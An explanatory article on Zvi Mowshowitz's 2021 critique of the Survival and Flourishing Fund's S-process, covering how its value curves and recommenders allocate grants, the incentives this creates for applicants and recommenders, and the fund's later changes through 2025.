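# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2021 critique of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

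## How did the fund's 2021 grant round work?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for a few wealthy donors who want to improve humanity's long-term chances of surviving and living well. The largest donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later became one of the main private backers of work on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, Oliver Habryka (2019) described SFF as a new fund that was taking over much of the grantmaking of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, and planned to give away $1 million to $2 million. SFF gave away $9.6 million in its second round of 2021.

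On 14 December 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, published *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, a long account of that round. He had served as one of its six recommenders, who evaluate applicants and direct a share of the money. He wanted to explain SFF's allocation method, the S-process, and to say where its incentives go wrong and how SFF might fix them. He also wanted more organisations to apply, since he thought too few had, and he gave his opinions of many that did. He warned that he held his views with varying confidence and had not had time to flag every guess.

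Much of the post concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then to act on them. EA has its own organisations, conferences and grantmaking funds, and one wing concentrates on threats to humanity's long-term future. SFF has no formal tie to the movement, and Mowshowitz says the person who runs SFF does not consider himself an effective altruist. Mowshowitz still thought that EA reputations, relationships and ways of framing questions had steered much of the round.

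### The donors, the applicants and the recommenders

In its *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021), the Survival and Flourishing Fund set an application deadline of 23 August and estimated that $8 million to $12 million would be distributed at the end of November. Larks (2021) shared the announcement on the movement's online forum in *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until August 23rd* and urged people working on related projects to apply because SFF had accepted a fairly high share of applicants in the past.

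Applicants had to be charities or have a charity that would receive the money for them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) asked each applicant for a "base amount" it was fairly confident of using, and let it add a larger, "ambitious" request with its own budget. Applicants also stated the smallest grant worth considering and could state a maximum. If the process arrived at $5,000 for an organisation whose minimum was $10,000, the organisation got nothing and the $5,000 went to others. Money above a stated maximum also went to other applicants.

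Tallinn, the Casey and Family Foundation, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb funded the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists grants that add up to $9.609 million for 17 organisations and projects. About 92% of that came from Tallinn, with $500,000 from the foundation and $250,000 from McCaleb.

Three of the six recommenders agreed to let SFF publish their names. They were Mowshowitz, Habryka, and Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR. The other three chose to stay anonymous, which Mowshowitz regretted but respected. SFF lets recommenders publish their own inputs to the process as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who want it.

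### The S-process, step by step

The "S" in "S-process" stands for "simulation". Recommenders and funders fill in a table of numbers, and software uses it to simulate many ways the funders could have delegated their money. The account below follows the order of events Mowshowitz describes and draws on SFF's announcement for the funders' side.

Tallinn first approached people he thought would make good recommenders. He then chose the final group from these candidates, using several rules of thumb and some deliberate randomness. He looked for varied viewpoints and a mix of new and returning recommenders.

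The six recommenders then read the applications and declared their conflicts of interest. At the first meeting they voted on those conflicts and decided who would investigate which applicants, based on who wanted to. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund the organisation. Mowshowitz thought this restriction mattered less than an outsider would expect, because an organisation only needs the support of whoever likes it most, and another recommender could often fund it instead.

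The first meeting also covered the goal, which was long-term survival and flourishing as the funders, chiefly Tallinn, would understand it. When Mowshowitz served again three years later, he similarly described the job in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* as judging charities by Tallinn's charitable goals. But the goal was broad enough that the six recommenders interpreted it through their own values and views of how the world works.

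Each recommender then made a first pass over the whole list, estimating how much good various amounts of money would do for each applicant. Each estimate was a marginal value curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do at an organisation, given what it has already received. In 2021, three numbers defined the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the line between them bent. Recommenders who thought the remaining options were worse than waiting could send money to "hold", a virtual applicant on the list that stood for keeping money back for later rounds.

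The recommenders then read further, spoke with applicants and met again. At the second meeting, and at an optional extra one, they voted on which discussions were likely to be most valuable, helped by software that showed where their curves differed. They could revise their numbers until late in the last meeting, when the inputs locked. By then they were focusing on choices that might still change a grant. Mowshowitz says they tried to fix clear mistakes in the rest of the table but did not think hard about entries unlikely to matter.

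The funders also filled in curves, which expressed how much they valued deferring to each recommender and so determined how much money each recommender directed. The recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least, or three times as much counting the money that recommenders returned through "hold". Since the recommenders did not set their own budgets, each had to enter numbers that would still make sense with a larger or smaller one.

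Finally, the software simulated handing out the money. Virtual stand-ins for the recommenders took turns, each giving $1,000 to whichever organisation its recommender's curves ranked highest at that moment. That $1,000 counted towards the organisation's total for everyone, moving it further along every recommender's curve before the next turn. The turns continued until the money was gone. A recommender's final list of grants can therefore look odd on its own, because colleagues may already have given enough to that person's favourites.

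### Why one champion is enough

An invented example shows how much this differs from ordinary scoring. Suppose recommenders A and B direct $100,000 each, and there are two applicants, X and Y. A values a dollar to X at 10 and a dollar to Y at 6. B values a dollar to X at 0 and a dollar to Y at 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume these values stay constant for the first $200,000 each applicant receives.

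| Applicant | A's score | B's score | Average score | Grant under the turns | Grant if the best average wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

On every turn A's stand-in picks X and B's stand-in picks Y, so each applicant gets $100,000. If A and B averaged their scores instead, Y would score higher for every dollar and get all the money.

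Taking turns produced more good than averaging by A's scores (1.6 million units against 1.2 million) but less by B's (600,000 against 1.2 million), because B regards half the money as wasted. X would have received the same grant even if B had thought it harmful rather than useless. The method lets enthusiasts fund projects that their colleagues dismiss, but it also means that any recommender may see money go to projects they consider worthless.

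A's scores are compared only with each other. If A multiplied them all by a hundred, the grants would not change, whereas under averaging this would move the whole $200,000 to X. Recommenders therefore don't need a common unit of good, and nobody gains by inflating all their scores.

SFF deliberately designed the system to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that excite all of them, and it warns that the resulting list does not represent the group's average opinion. In this round, the funders could make some final adjustments to the software's amounts, and they could also make grants that the process had not endorsed.

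### Where Mowshowitz stood

Mowshowitz says early on that he is not an effective altruist. He has many friends in the movement, but he does not share its ethical frameworks or what he takes to be its way of making decisions. He worries that it increasingly rewards what looks good on its own measures, that it favours insiders, and that it psychologically damages many of its members. He acknowledges that he does not argue for most of these claims.

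Mowshowitz compares EA with "what it can and should be", given the nearly impossible tasks it has set itself, and not with the more popular alternatives, which he thinks are far worse. This is why his post can be so critical of EA and still so warm about the people who ran the round. He writes that all the recommenders took the work seriously, tried to cooperate instead of playing strategically, and helped one another think even where they disagreed. Most of them reasoned in broadly EA terms. One shared many of his concerns, and he believes the two of them changed some decisions but mostly failed to get their central points across.

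His praise, however, depends on accepting the assumptions of the EA framework. He says that for people who reject them, the recommenders' unusual virtue does not make the proceedings much less "horrifying".

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to this language in the comments. He appreciated that Mowshowitz had stated his standard openly, but found it hard to think of something as "deeply, deeply wrong" and "horrifying" while remembering that it was unusually good compared with the alternatives. He suspected that many other readers would have the same trouble. He thought that the higher a critic's standard, the more careful the critic should be about how strong words bias people's judgement.

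Mowshowitz replied that by "wrong" he meant mistaken, and that he had aimed the word at specific things within EA. Similarly, he said, someone can think the National Football League is exceptional and still think there is something deeply wrong with how it handles concussions. He had used "horrifying" to address readers who already felt that way and tell them that they should still think somewhat better of the recommenders. He had not said that he was horrified himself, but he conceded that on reflection he was, by the way people in the movement seek money and power and fail to notice where that has led others.

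Mowshowitz has a fair case on the wording, since the passage does attribute the horror to people with other perspectives. But Ngo's claim was about what readers would take away, and clarifying what the sentences meant doesn't answer it. Another exchange under the post lends Ngo some support. A student who ran a college EA group asked what the "very large, very deep, very central disagreements" were, and offered to think less of organised EA if there was good reason to. Mowshowitz answered that he had deliberately held back the details. He wanted people to reason from the information he had given, and he did not think that moving "for" or "against" EA was the right response. The student pointed out that someone who barely knows any EA professionals lacks the background to reason from that information. Such a reader learns that a well-informed person is alarmed, but not much about why. Withholding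 the details probably worked better for insiders, who could compare his descriptions of the round with what they had seen themselves.

### How readers received the post

The most direct endorsement came from Habryka, who recommended the post to grantmakers in a 2023 comment. He was a fellow recommender in the round, and he leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $880,000 from it. The conflict rules should have kept him from directing any of that money himself. He was well placed to judge the description's accuracy, but he was hardly an independent reviewer.

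Lightcone also runs LessWrong, the forum where Mowshowitz posted his account. Its users vote each year on which posts have kept their value. *The 2021 Review Phase* describes this annual review partly as a way for the Lightcone team to learn how well the site is doing. Users nominated 452 posts from 2021, and 149 received at least one written review. According to the *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, 238 people voted and the SFF post finished 97th of the 149.

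That is a middling result, but the voters were comparing an insider's report on one grant round with essays of much wider interest, such as how to weigh evidence or when transformative AI might arrive. The result is weak evidence about whether funders learned anything from the post. The organisers paid out several dozen awards, the smallest being honourable mentions of $100 each, but *Prizes for the 2021 Review* does not list the post.

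## What did the process reward in applicants?

Mowshowitz's post gives ten pieces of advice on what gets an organisation funded by SFF, though he said that neither he nor anyone else would prefer organisations to behave this way. He published the advice because insiders already had a good idea of how the process worked, and he thought secrecy would only increase their advantage.

Mowshowitz's easiest piece of advice was to apply. The 17 recipients got about $565,000 on average, while a quick, honest application took very little effort. He knew of one group that applied with almost no hope and got nothing, and he thought applying had still been a good bet. His other nine pieces of advice follow from the shape of the value curves, the recommenders' lack of time, and their caution.

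### Why it paid to ask for more

An applicant's request mattered most through its effect on the curve's end point, the "last useful dollar". By default, the value of money fell in a straight line from the first dollar to that point. Mowshowitz gives no formula, but his description fits this reconstruction:

v(x) = v₀(1 − x/L)

Here x is the money the applicant has already received in the round, v₀ is the value of its first dollar, and L is its last useful dollar. Suppose the recommender thinks a dollar kept for later rounds is worth h. It then makes sense to fund the applicant until v(x) falls to h, which happens at

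x = L(1 − h/v₀)

Suppose h is half of v₀. An applicant with room for $200,000 gets $100,000, and an applicant with room for $400,000 gets $200,000. The second applicant gets more only because it persuaded the recommender that it could use more money. Its first dollar is worth no more than the other applicant's.

The straight line makes the value of early money depend on the uses for later money. The 100,000th dollar is worth half as much as the first when L is $200,000 and three-quarters as much when L is $400,000, even though the organisation might spend it on the same thing in both cases.

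An applicant with an ambitious budget also had to convince only one recommender. The $1,000 turns continued until no recommender's stand-in would give the applicant more, so if the recommenders had enough money, the applicant received the largest sum that any of them would have given it alone. Mowshowitz saw one organisation receive the highest of the recommenders' estimates of how much it could use.

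Concavity, the remaining input, could partly fix this by bending the line so that value stayed high for longer and then fell more steeply. A simple formula for such a bend, though not necessarily SFF's, is v(x) = v₀(1 − (x/L)^k), where k = 1 gives the straight line. With h still at half of v₀, the applicant with room for $200,000 gets about $168,000 when k = 4 and about $187,000 when k = 10. This matches Mowshowitz's remark that a recommender could use concavity to give an applicant almost its full amount, but never all of it. He also thought that choosing an extreme bend just to hit a target was a hack, and rather dishonest if one took the inputs seriously.

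Recommenders could not draw a step because the tool required concave curves. Many organisations have good uses for a certain amount of money and could find something to do with more if they had to. On a graph, the curve for such an organisation would stay high, drop, and then stay low. The recommender had to leave out the low stretch and give too little, or include it and probably give too much. Mowshowitz understood why SFF had built the tool this way, since it forced recommenders to be concrete and kept them from drawing curves that made no sense. SFF was already planning to let them enter any curve that only went down.

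Mowshowitz therefore advised applicants to ask for a lot and to have a credible account of how they would spend it, so that recommenders could enter a high last dollar "with straight faces". Even arguing that the organisation would not need to raise money the next year might be enough. He acknowledged that applicants could overdo this, and that those who asked for less were more likely to get something and to get the full amount. But recommenders did not fully correct for the effect of request size. He regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group he was excited about, and blamed the default curves and the fact that Topos had asked for only a reasonable amount.

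### Judging strangers quickly

The recommenders could not look closely at most applicants, so applicants who were easy to judge had an advantage. Mowshowitz advised organisations to have a "legible" story, meaning one that a stranger could quickly recognise as a way of doing good, and to fit it into an existing cause. A plan to write AI policy papers met this test because everyone knew what such papers were for, whether or not they changed any policy. Recommenders were also receptive to plans to gain influence, raise more money or pass grants on to others. He pointed out that the activities EA people count as legible tend to increase EA's influence.

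Applicants also had to meet a minimum standard of competence and show that they would stick to the approved cause. One recommender's vague worry about whether an organisation could carry out its plans could badly hurt its chances of funding. Mowshowitz compared this to academia, where several small, concrete results make someone look reliable, but a few failed attempts at something huge make people wonder what is wrong with them. This is a problem because the most valuable projects may well be ones that will probably fail.

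Knowing insiders helped applicants. Insiders heard about the round and knew how to apply. Recommenders who knew them, or trusted someone who did, could skip hours of checking. Credible EA labels also made people comfortable, partly because they expected such applicants to follow the community's unwritten rules. But being too close could also hurt an applicant. The recommenders decided that Mowshowitz had a conflict of interest with Lightcone, and he believes this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

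Mowshowitz objected that the fund would end up giving money to people who were skilled at seeking it. He thought recommenders should go and find good outsiders, and he recruited one applicant himself when he learned that the rules allowed it. An insider's reputation can still be good evidence, especially if a recommender has worked with them for years.

### The price of looking risky

The last three pieces of advice were to avoid obvious potential harms, avoid associations that make people uncomfortable, and not be caught lying. Recommenders were free to fund projects that their colleagues thought harmful, but they listened to one another, and several organisations lost early support as a result. Cheap projects with little upside could get funded because they seemed unlikely to hurt anyone. This favours modest, harmless-looking work over important work with visible risks.

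The recommenders also discussed whether scientific progress and economic growth might be harmful because they could bring dangerous AI sooner. They agreed to treat progress as good but to value it less because of that risk. They made an exception for work that specifically sped up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

Mowshowitz was ambivalent about the penalty for bad associations. He thought a fund needs some way to keep out bad actors, but in practice an applicant's fate could depend on whether anyone complained loudly. One organisation also got substantially less than it otherwise would have because of a disputed calculation of its impact. He had no doubt that a clear and material lie should count severely against an applicant, so some of his advice describes the process working as it should.

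### Too much money

These incentives mattered more because SFF had plenty of money in 2021 and few places to put it. Any one recommender allocating the whole $9.6 million alone would have returned a substantial part of it. The six spent nearly all of it only because they combined their favourites. An applicant was therefore competing mainly with the option of keeping the money for later, and Mowshowitz describes the test as mostly pass or fail. Being acceptable and having room for a large grant could help an applicant far more than being someone's favourite, though that helped too.

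This invented example uses the reconstructed formula to show why. The same recommender evaluates two applicants, and the "bar" is the value of the best other use for the money.

| Applicant | Value of first dollar | Last useful dollar | Grant if the bar is 4 | Grant if the bar is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small but excellent | 10 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Large but decent | 6 | $1,000,000 | $333,000 | $0 |

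The large applicant gets more than five times as much as the excellent one when money is plentiful and the bar is low, but nothing when money is scarce and better applicants raise the bar. Scarcity still leaves a reward for exaggeration, because any applicant that clears the bar can double its grant by claiming it could usefully spend twice as much.

Mowshowitz called this condition "too much money", borrowing the phrase from the poker player Antonio Esfandiari. He thought cryptocurrency was the main cause, since many people in or near EA had bought in early and become rich. He worried that organisations that received large grants might no longer have to prove themselves. They might also feel pressure to spend quickly and take on work they could not do well, wasting the time of people who could have done something valuable elsewhere. Large grants could also attract people who mainly cared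 about money, start fights over control, and discourage other donors who no longer felt needed.

Mowshowitz also thought that organisations that raise and spend money find it easier to raise more, so they have strong reasons to grow and few reasons to stay small or close when they have finished their work. The recommenders told a few recipients not to feel obliged to spend the money soon. He did not know whether this would help, because a recipient might still think that spending it was the way to get another large grant.

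Mowshowitz wrote that it would be crazy to say EA had too much money if one considered everything money can do, such as buying Twitter, then worth about $33 billion, and running it for the public good. His complaint was about money that could only go to existing charities of a familiar kind. SFF was short of such charities in 2021, and new projects were also hard to find. When Mowshowitz asked the economist Robin Hanson about projects using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, Hanson had ideas but nobody to carry them out.

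### What had changed by 2024

Three years later the shortage had reversed. In Mowshowitz's account of the 2024 round, there were more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and nearly every organisation wanted to grow. Several good ones asked for more than a recommender's entire budget (around $1 million), and some asked for a large share of the whole round. He also thought waiting had become a worse option, because very powerful AI might arrive soon and governments would soon decide how to regulate it. But the bar for applicants still rose, because each dollar had so many other good uses.

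Many applicants were doing what Mowshowitz had described in 2021. They asked for a lot of money, often far more than they had ever spent, and told legible stories that linked them to credible people and avoided obvious risks. He did not regret his post, but he now had to watch for people gaming the system. He went through his evaluations separately to check whether each request was reasonable for that organisation. He tried to reward modest requests, and he considered how many months of funding an applicant wanted, whether it was asking for its full budget, and whether it planned to grow faster than is usually wise.

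SFF had also begun letting recommenders build their curves from several straight pieces, so Mowshowitz could say that an imaginary charity, Acme, should get $100,000 with very high priority and little or nothing after that. Under the straight line of 2021, with waiting worth half as much as the first dollar, Acme would have received $50,000 if the recommender thought it could use $100,000, and $250,000 if the recommender thought it could use $500,000. With the new curve, it would get about $100,000 in either case. He guessed that asking for more still helped slightly on average, but much less than before, and it definitely backfired with at least one recommender.

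More flexible curves still depend on what people enter. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman (2026) wrote that when he was a recommender in the 2026 round, a colleague's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed them after Stein-Perlman objected. A recommender replied that they might be that colleague and that the numbers made more sense in context. If the original curves were a mistake, it hurt large applicants, whereas the 2021 default had helped them.

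Outsiders remained at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz asked himself whether the process had an insider-outsider problem and answered, "Oh, hell yes." He was most confident in a project when someone he trusted worked on it or vouched for it, or when he could verify impressive work himself. He tried to correct for this but thought he had probably not done enough. He still told outsiders to apply, because the possible reward was so large compared with the effort.

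Applicants also had to pass a new filter. To enter the main round, they normally needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants, which members of a separate panel can award quickly. Mowshowitz found that this greatly raised the average quality of the applications he read. It also means an unknown applicant has to impress one group of busy people before another will consider it. Applying may have become harder too. Stein-Perlman calls the form exceptionally long and thinks it puts off promising projects. The head of the company that runs SFF's process replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete with serious ones for attention.

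Mowshowitz pushed back against one of the old incentives by making legibility less useful for winning his share of the money, though not necessarily anyone else's. He gave extra weight to organisations that other funders would find hard to understand, and less to large grants for organisations with an obvious case. For example, he admired METR's work testing advanced AI models but expected it to find money elsewhere.

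SFF has since added a reward for applicants who accept matching pledges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that applicants could take some or all of their money as a pledge that pays out only if other donors give too. The software boosted the evaluations of those who did, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. SFF wanted to make organisations less dependent on its funding, but the boost also favours applicants who are good at fundraising.

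### Did the post cause the larger requests?

Mowshowitz's 2021 post probably doesn't explain most of the change, though he gave this part of his 2024 account a joking title about the consequences of his own actions. The timing fits, and some applicants had surely read his advice. But organisations working on AI had many more opportunities by 2024, after ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject, and growing organisations often ask for more than they have ever spent. Legible plans and credible supporters are also standard advice for grant applicants.

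Requests from 2022 would be a better test, because applicants could have read the post by then but ChatGPT did not appear until that November. If requests had already jumped relative to past budgets, the post would look more important. But SFF's announcements list what organisations received, not what they asked for, and Mowshowitz served in 2021 and 2024 but not in between, so neither source can separate the two explanations. Growth in the field probably accounts for most of the increase, though the post may have encouraged some applicants to ask for more.

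The table below shows how the supply of money from SFF changed. The middle column adds up the rounds in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The right-hand column covers all of SFF's programmes and comes from a February 2026 copy of SFF's home page in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*.

| Year | Announced rounds | SFF's home page |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | $2 million |
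| 2020 | $5.4 million | $5 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | $20 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | $16 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | $33 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $41 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $35 million |

The 2023 rounds include $9.62 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which accounts for nearly all of that year's difference. In 2024 SFF also began making grants outside the rounds through a small committee, which probably explains part of the gap in the other direction. The 2022 figures differ by about $2 million for no obvious reason.

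SFF gave away $19.86 million in its main 2024 round, almost the same amount as in its two 2021 rounds combined and about twice as much as in the one Mowshowitz described. But by 2024 there were more applicants, and they were larger.

The funders have responded to some of this demand. Every round since the second half of 2022 has paid out more than the top of SFF's advance estimate, and the 2025 round paid out $34.9 million against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. SFF still published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) to point other donors to work that Tallinn's money had not covered.

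The supply of grant money, which cryptocurrency had made plentiful in 2021, could change again. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that funders such as Tallinn now have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could leave them with far less to give.

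## What problems did the process pose for recommenders?

Recommenders had to turn their opinions into numbers, and Mowshowitz thought the numbers could not be what anyone really believed, because true estimates of how much good a dollar does at different charities should differ by orders of magnitude. Everyone instead entered something close to a ranking, which gave little idea of how much better one applicant was than another.

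The distances between scores affect the grants. Suppose a recommender believes that the first dollar at X does a hundred times as much good as the first dollar at Y, and that X could use $200,000. With the straight-line curve, the recommender's stand-in would give X $198,000 before giving Y anything. If the recommender instead scores X at 10 and Y at 5, Y starts to get money once X has $100,000. Compressed scores therefore spread money more evenly than the recommender's beliefs justify. Compression has some merit, since nobody can really measure impact to within a factor of a hundred, and one wild overestimate could otherwise use up a whole budget.

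Recommenders also could not compare one person's numbers with another's. This didn't affect the software, but when a recommender gave an applicant a very low score, the others could not tell from the number whether it meant indifference or alarm.

### Who pays for a shared favourite?

A recommender who knows that colleagues like an applicant has a reason to let them fund that applicant. In an invented example, recommenders A and B direct $100,000 each, and both think X is the best applicant, worth 10 units of value per dollar. A's second choice is Y, and B's is Z. Each recommender values their own second choice at 6 units per dollar and the other's at zero. Each applicant can use up to $100,000, and the value per dollar stays constant up to that amount.

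| What A and B enter | X gets | Y gets | Z gets | Total good, by A's values | Total good, by B's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| B ranks Z first | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| A ranks Y first and B ranks Z first | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |

If both are honest, they split the cost of X, the applicant they both like best, and each has $50,000 left for a second choice. If B pretends to prefer Z, A pays for all of X, Z gets twice as much, and Y gets nothing. But if A also pretends to prefer a second choice, X gets nothing. Game theorists call this "chicken", a game in which each player wants the other to swerve first and both lose badly if neither does.

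Mowshowitz saw his colleagues resist scoring strategically. The process depended on this restraint, because the software could not distinguish strategic scores from honest ones. Recommenders learned from one another in meetings, but they also found out which applicants their colleagues were likely to fund, and they could still change their scores afterwards.

It is also hard to say where strategic scoring begins. In the 2024 round, Mowshowitz gave much lower scores to "meta" work, which supports other charities instead of tackling a problem directly, and to programmes that bring new people into the field. He did so partly because he thought money and time were too short for such work, and partly because he expected others to rank it highly. He was open about this, and a dollar does achieve less at a charity that someone else is about to fund. But if every recommender reasons this way about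 the same charity, it may get too little.

Mowshowitz also says he tried to pay less attention than others did to what was "fair" for SFF to fund, or to which other funders had said yes or no. He admits that one ends up caring anyway, especially when other major funders are withdrawing from whole areas.

### One enthusiast and five doubters

The S-process was subject to the unilateralist's curse because a single recommender could get an applicant funded. The curse is the tendency for a harmful action to happen when any one member of a group can take it alone. Even if most members judge the action correctly, the most optimistic member can go ahead.

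An example with invented probabilities shows how large the effect can be. Each of the six recommenders has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and only a 30% chance of appreciating a good but odd project. For simplicity, the six judge independently.

| Project | Chance that a given recommender likes it | Chance that at least one of six likes it | Chance that at least four of six like it |
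|---|---|---|---|
| Good but odd | 30% | 88% | 7% |
| Harmful but appealing | 10% | 47% | 0.1% |

Letting one champion decide funds most of the odd projects that a majority vote would reject, but it also funds nearly half of the harmful ones. With twelve recommenders, the chance that at least one likes the harmful project rises to 72%. The real recommenders discussed the applicants and often relied on the same information, so their mistakes were not independent and the gap between the last two columns would be smaller.

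The formula made the problem worse because it barely separated "not great" from "actively terrible". Either verdict only kept the objector's own money away.

A recommender who objected to a grant could try to persuade the others, and this sometimes worked. They could also issue an ultimatum, threatening to do something unpleasant unless a colleague dropped the grant. This could stop a truly harmful grant, but it could also reward whoever was most willing to make threats. Once recommenders start threatening each other, they will find it hard to keep sharing their honest opinions.

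The rules had also let a single objector veto a grant's inclusion on SFF's public list. All six recommenders agreed to give up this power, even though Mowshowitz would have vetoed one grant. A group might give up such a veto because it works against the main purpose of the process, since a project is much harder to fund if it needs to have no determined opponents as well as one enthusiast. The veto also made ultimatums easier, since anyone could threaten to block a colleague's favourite. And leaving a grant off the list might only have hidden it, because the funders could make it anyway.

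### The case for letting one person decide

One commenter under the 2021 post argued for the champion rule in terms of variance, the spread of possible results. The commenter said that if humanity is currently on course to lose, it should take bets with more variance, but that most or all group decision procedures reduce variance. A committee that needs broad agreement will tend to choose projects that no member objects to.

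The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) similarly tells applicants that the S-process is "hits-based giving" and delegates to the recommenders' judgement. Hits-based giving means accepting that many grants will achieve little, in the hope that a few will achieve enough to make up for them.

Mowshowitz thought even this process took too few risks in 2024. It was hard to support abstract mathematics on the chance that it would change the world, or a policy group that seemed out of its depth but might succeed. Organisations had to justify themselves each time they sought more money, and they gained little from an outsized success because many were already "fully funded". One proposed remedy is to pay organisations retrospectively for big successes, but he found little enthusiasm for doing this on the necessary scale.

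The variance argument works for projects that might simply fail. If five recommenders correctly judge a project useless, funding it loses the grant and whatever else the money and people could have done. If they correctly judge it dangerous, the loss could be far larger. A process meant to fund bold bets therefore especially needs to distinguish between these two objections, which the 2021 formula did badly.

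### Three possible repairs

Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative scores that their colleagues could see. A recommender who thought an organization would do harm could then record that view, and a colleague who wanted to fund it would at least know there was something to discuss. The colleague could still fund the organization, so the process would keep the benefit of having champions.

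He also wanted recommenders to be able to choose how much other people's objections affected their own allocations. Suppose recommender A scores applicant X at 10 and the best alternative at 6, while recommender B scores X at −8. If A counts a quarter of B's objection, X's score falls to 8 and A still funds it. If A counts three-quarters, the score falls to 4 and A funds the alternative instead.

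One weakness is that A and B may use the scale differently, so B's −8 may not mean what A's −8 would. B also has a reason to exaggerate once negative scores can affect where other people's money goes. Even at a weight of one quarter, a −80 from B would keep X from being funded. A limit on how negative scores could go would help, as would A's freedom to ignore B altogether.

His remaining proposal addressed who pays. The process would first fund whatever most recommenders would fund if acting alone, and the recommenders would then take turns. In the example with A and B, "most" has to mean both, and I assume they split the cost of the first stage equally.

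If both are honest, X gets its $100,000 in the first stage, and A and B each have $50,000 left for Y and Z. Suppose B instead ranks Z first but still scores X above saving the money for later. With the full $200,000 to spend alone, B would fund both Z and X, so X still qualifies for the first stage, B still pays half, and the result is the same as when both are honest.

The repair fails if B scores X at zero. X then has only A's support, so A pays for all of it and Y gets nothing. B runs some risk by doing this. If A unexpectedly declines to fund X, B's stand-in won't fund it either, even if there is nothing better to fund. There is also a good chance that colleagues would notice a zero for an applicant B had praised.

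The proposal to fund popular applicants first would have suited 2021 better than later rounds. It leaves enough for everyone's unusual favourites when money is plentiful, but if money is scarce, the popular applicants could use up most of it before any recommender gets to fund a personal favourite.

### Large grants on little investigation

A scoring rule can't make up for recommenders not knowing enough about the applicants. The 2021 round involved four meetings of several hours each, further conversations between recommenders, calls with some applicants and many hours of reading. Mowshowitz wrote that this felt like a lot of time, but far less than the size of the grants justified. Fifteen of the 17 recipients got at least $100,000, and two got more than $1 million.

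Mowshowitz wanted to hire researchers to do some of the investigating. The cost would have been small compared with the grants, since even 1% of the round was about $96,000. A commenter agreed, having long hoped that SFF and similar funds would try this, and thought a shortage of people to do grantmaking was holding the field back.

In a separate discussion of personal assistants, another commenter observed that people can rarely pay someone equally competent to think about their problems as deeply as they do, and that repeatable tasks are the easiest to delegate. By that standard, a hired researcher could usefully check every applicant's budget, past results and references, but it would be harder to delegate deciding whether an unusual research programme has any promise. Even the routine checks would have helped outsiders, whom recommenders could not vouch for from memory.

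### What SFF changed

SFF soon let recommenders object to grants publicly, though they could not veto them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) put an asterisk beside any grant in its list for the first half of 2022 that a recommender wished to "disendorse" publicly, with more asterisks for more objectors. Only one of the 32 grants, $100,000 to the Earth Law Center, was marked. The list for the round Mowshowitz described has no such marks.

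SFF made the change in the first round after his post, but its announcement gives no reason for it and does not mention him. The recommenders had already discussed the veto among themselves, so SFF could have had the idea without reading his account.

Disendorsement makes it public that somebody objected, but the money can still go out. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund marked two recommendations as disendorsed, $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology and $667,000 for Ovelle Bio. The second had at least two objectors. Together they made up about 2% of the money recommended. The marks don't show how strongly anyone objected or why.

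By 2024, SFF was also allocating some money according to the recommenders' average opinion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean Recommender", a virtual participant whose curves were the average of everyone else's. This virtual recommender's share was $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended that year, or about 9%. Three organisations, including The Future Society with $97,000, got their entire recommendation from that share. The virtual recommender therefore helps applicants that many recommenders like moderately but none puts at the top.

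Averaging brings back the problem of incomparable scales, since a plain average gives the most influence to whoever enters the largest numbers. In 2024, SFF described the average as "equal weighted". In 2025, it said it weighted the curves to give each recommender equal influence, which removes the benefit of inflating every score. SFF may already have done this in 2024 and described it less precisely. The virtual recommender's share grew slightly in 2025, to $3.58 million of $34.33 million, so individual recommenders still directed about nine-tenths of the money.

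An average can also hide disagreement, since a few very high scores can evidently outweigh much indifference or opposition. Ovelle Bio received $108,000 despite the public objections, although the recommenders in two of that year's three tracks gave it nothing.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also kept six recommenders in a Main Track and added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track with three each. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) explains that certain values are hard to represent through bipartisan consensus because the political left or right tends to champion them. Separate groups would give strong supporters of each value some money to direct.

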